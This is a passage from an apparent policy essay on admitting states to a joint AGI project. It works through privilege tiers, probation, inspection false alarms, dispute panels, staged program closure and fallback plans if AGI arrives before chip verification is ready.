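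These positions can all change, because the loss from abusing a privilege depends on the model. Interface access to a model that helps with paperwork might have an L of 10, while access to one that can plan cyberattacks might have an L of 100. At a 5% chance of abuse, the project could grant access to the first model without inspection, but to the second only if it would catch more than 80% of abuse. An agreement should therefore name the models that each tier can use.

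### Probation and promotion

New entrants could spend a probationary period with interface access and a small chip allowance while inspectors check their declarations. Suppose 5% of entrants intend to cheat, and each year of probation exposes half of those not yet caught. The chance that an entrant with a clean record intends to cheat falls to about 2.6% after one year and 1.3% after two. A privilege with a benefit of 1, a loss of 100 and a detection rate of 60% requires this chance to be below 2.5%, so the entrant would qualify after two years.

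This assumes that cheats start cheating immediately. A patient cheat would follow every rule until it got the privilege it wanted. If half of cheats were patient, two clean years would reduce the chance that the entrant is a cheat only to 3.2%, and even indefinite probation would leave it at about 2.6%, slightly above the limit. Better inspection of how the privilege is used would help more than longer probation. If inspectors caught 70% of abuse, the entrant could qualify with a chance of up to 3.3%, so two years would again be enough. Founding members could also ask for a step that a patient cheat would find expensive, such as placing training chips in custody.

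But a secret program that stays idle for two years may fall far behind unless its team can learn from published research or from the joint project.

The agreement should set the criteria for promotion from the start, and an entrant that meets them should move up automatically unless inspectors object for a listed reason. If promotion required a new vote, a founding member could block it over a trade dispute. Automatic promotion should not extend to access to model weights, because the project cannot undo a mistake there.

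### Suspension and disputed findings

If founding members suspended an entrant as soon as inspectors raised an alarm, they could suspend more honest states than cheating ones. Suppose inspectors conduct 1,000 yearly reviews, and the state under review is cheating in 5% of them. If inspectors flag 80% of the cheating states and 5% of the honest ones, they would raise 40 correct alarms and about 48 false ones.

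A second, independent check with the same error rates would confirm the accusations against 32 of the 40 cheats and only two or three of the honest states. More than nine in ten of the remaining accusations would be correct. But a second power meter of the same design would not count as independent.

The project could therefore respond in two stages. After an alarm, it would delay the entrant's next chip delivery and any promotion, but leave its interface access and vote in place. After independent confirmation, it would suspend the privileges connected to the breach. An entrant that mislabeled a cluster, for example, might lose the right to buy chips but keep its model access for hospitals. If inspectors thought a dangerous training run was under way, they would need the power to stop it immediately and review the evidence afterward.

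Some findings will remain disputed. For example, a network tap might fail for nine days, and the entrant might blame a power cut while a founding member suspects sabotage. A panel that neither side controls could examine the records and decide within, say, 60 days. Neither the entrant nor its accuser should vote on the result. A government's secret intelligence alone could justify an extra inspection, but it shouldn't keep a suspension in force, because the entrant can't answer it.

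If the panel still couldn't decide, the burden of proof should depend on what the privilege puts at risk. Founding members can cut off interface access in minutes, so they should have to show a breach. For weights, the entrant should have to explain the gap before it receives anything more. An entrant that the panel clears should automatically regain its place and receive the computing time or chips it missed, because founding members would otherwise lose nothing by making false accusations.

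### Paying now for privileges that may never come

An entrant may close its program now and wait years for privileges that founding members later decide not to grant. The nuclear powers' unfulfilled promise to disarm and the frequent changes in American chip rules give it some reason to worry. The founders also have less incentive to grant the privileges over time, because the project needs the entrant's contribution less as its models improve.

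Exchanging smaller steps would limit the entrant's loss if a promise is broken. Suppose the entrant would lose 20 by closing its whole program and receiving nothing, and it puts the chance of a broken promise at 25%, so its expected loss is 5. If it instead closed the program in five steps, each worth 4, and waited for a delivery after every step, it could lose only 4 before it stopped, and its expected loss would be at most 1. Some steps are hard to divide, however. Once the senior researchers have left, the program may be over even if the schedule has steps left, so their departure should come after the entrant has received most of what it is due.

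The entrant also needs to know which model it is getting, because founding members could promise their best model and secretly serve a cheaper one. Anthropic is developing a system called FlashProve that would let a provider commit to a model and then prove that each answer came from it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026). Such a proof would make the promise of interface access much easier to check, though it would not rule out a better model running elsewhere.

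A harder problem is that founding members could use the rule as an excuse to withhold promotions. They could raise their estimate of L whenever a promotion came due, and the entrant could hardly prove them wrong. An independent body could make the estimates and publish its reasons, but it might honestly conclude that a new model was too dangerous to share. Founding members should therefore ask entrants to contribute only in exchange for privileges that already pass the rule, such as interface access to a named model and a fixed chip allowance.

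### If AGI arrives before verification is ready

Verification may also come too late. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028, and a simple forecast by the research organization METR has AI doing more than 99% of the tasks involved by 2032. Automating research could bring AGI much closer, though it would not itself be AGI. Shapira's *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027* links to a METR assessment that Anthropic progressed about twice as fast in October as it had before, and to a new AI Futures Project forecast that moves an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, back to 2027.

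If serious work on verification began in January 2027, the technology would be ready between early 2028 and early 2029 by Plan A's estimate, while a five-year effort would end in 2032. Forecasts of AI progress are no more certain. IFP notes that Epoch AI's tests had shown no recent acceleration in AI capabilities as of August 2026, and that full automation might only keep progress on its current trend. Still, founding members would be unwise to count on AI advancing slowly enough, and verification being ready early enough, for both optimistic forecasts to hold.

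One response is to stop making AI chips instead of relying on elaborate verification. David Krueger, an AI researcher, proposed this to a Canadian parliamentary committee in testimony on openparliament.ca, saying that there may be only a few years left. He would shut the chip factories, which he considers more robust than a complicated system of technical checks. Inspectors could confirm that a large factory had closed more easily than they could identify a training run. But Krueger wants to stop the development of more powerful AI, and a joint AGI project exists to develop it. The project could still adopt part of his idea by requiring founding members and entrants to stop adding training chips until inspectors can monitor the ones they already have.

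The project could also begin with existing methods. Counting chips, visiting declared sites and posting inspectors in laboratories depend more on permission than on new technology, and they would support the privileges that require less verification. AI might speed up the design of better tools, but it would help less with installing meters on 62,500 servers or persuading a parliament to admit foreign inspectors.

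These methods would not be enough if AGI arrived early, because misusing it would cause far greater losses than misusing today's models. Even interface access might then fail to meet the rule. An entrant that had closed its own program would be denied the new model when it had most reason to want access, and founding members would have a sound argument for excluding that entrant.

The entry agreement should plan for this case. It could require founding members to withhold any model above an agreed capability level from their own companies, as well as from entrants, until inspectors were ready. If the founders refused to accept that delay, the agreement could guarantee entrants continued use of the older models and a share of the income from the new one. Neither arrangement would require entrants to prove anything about their computers.
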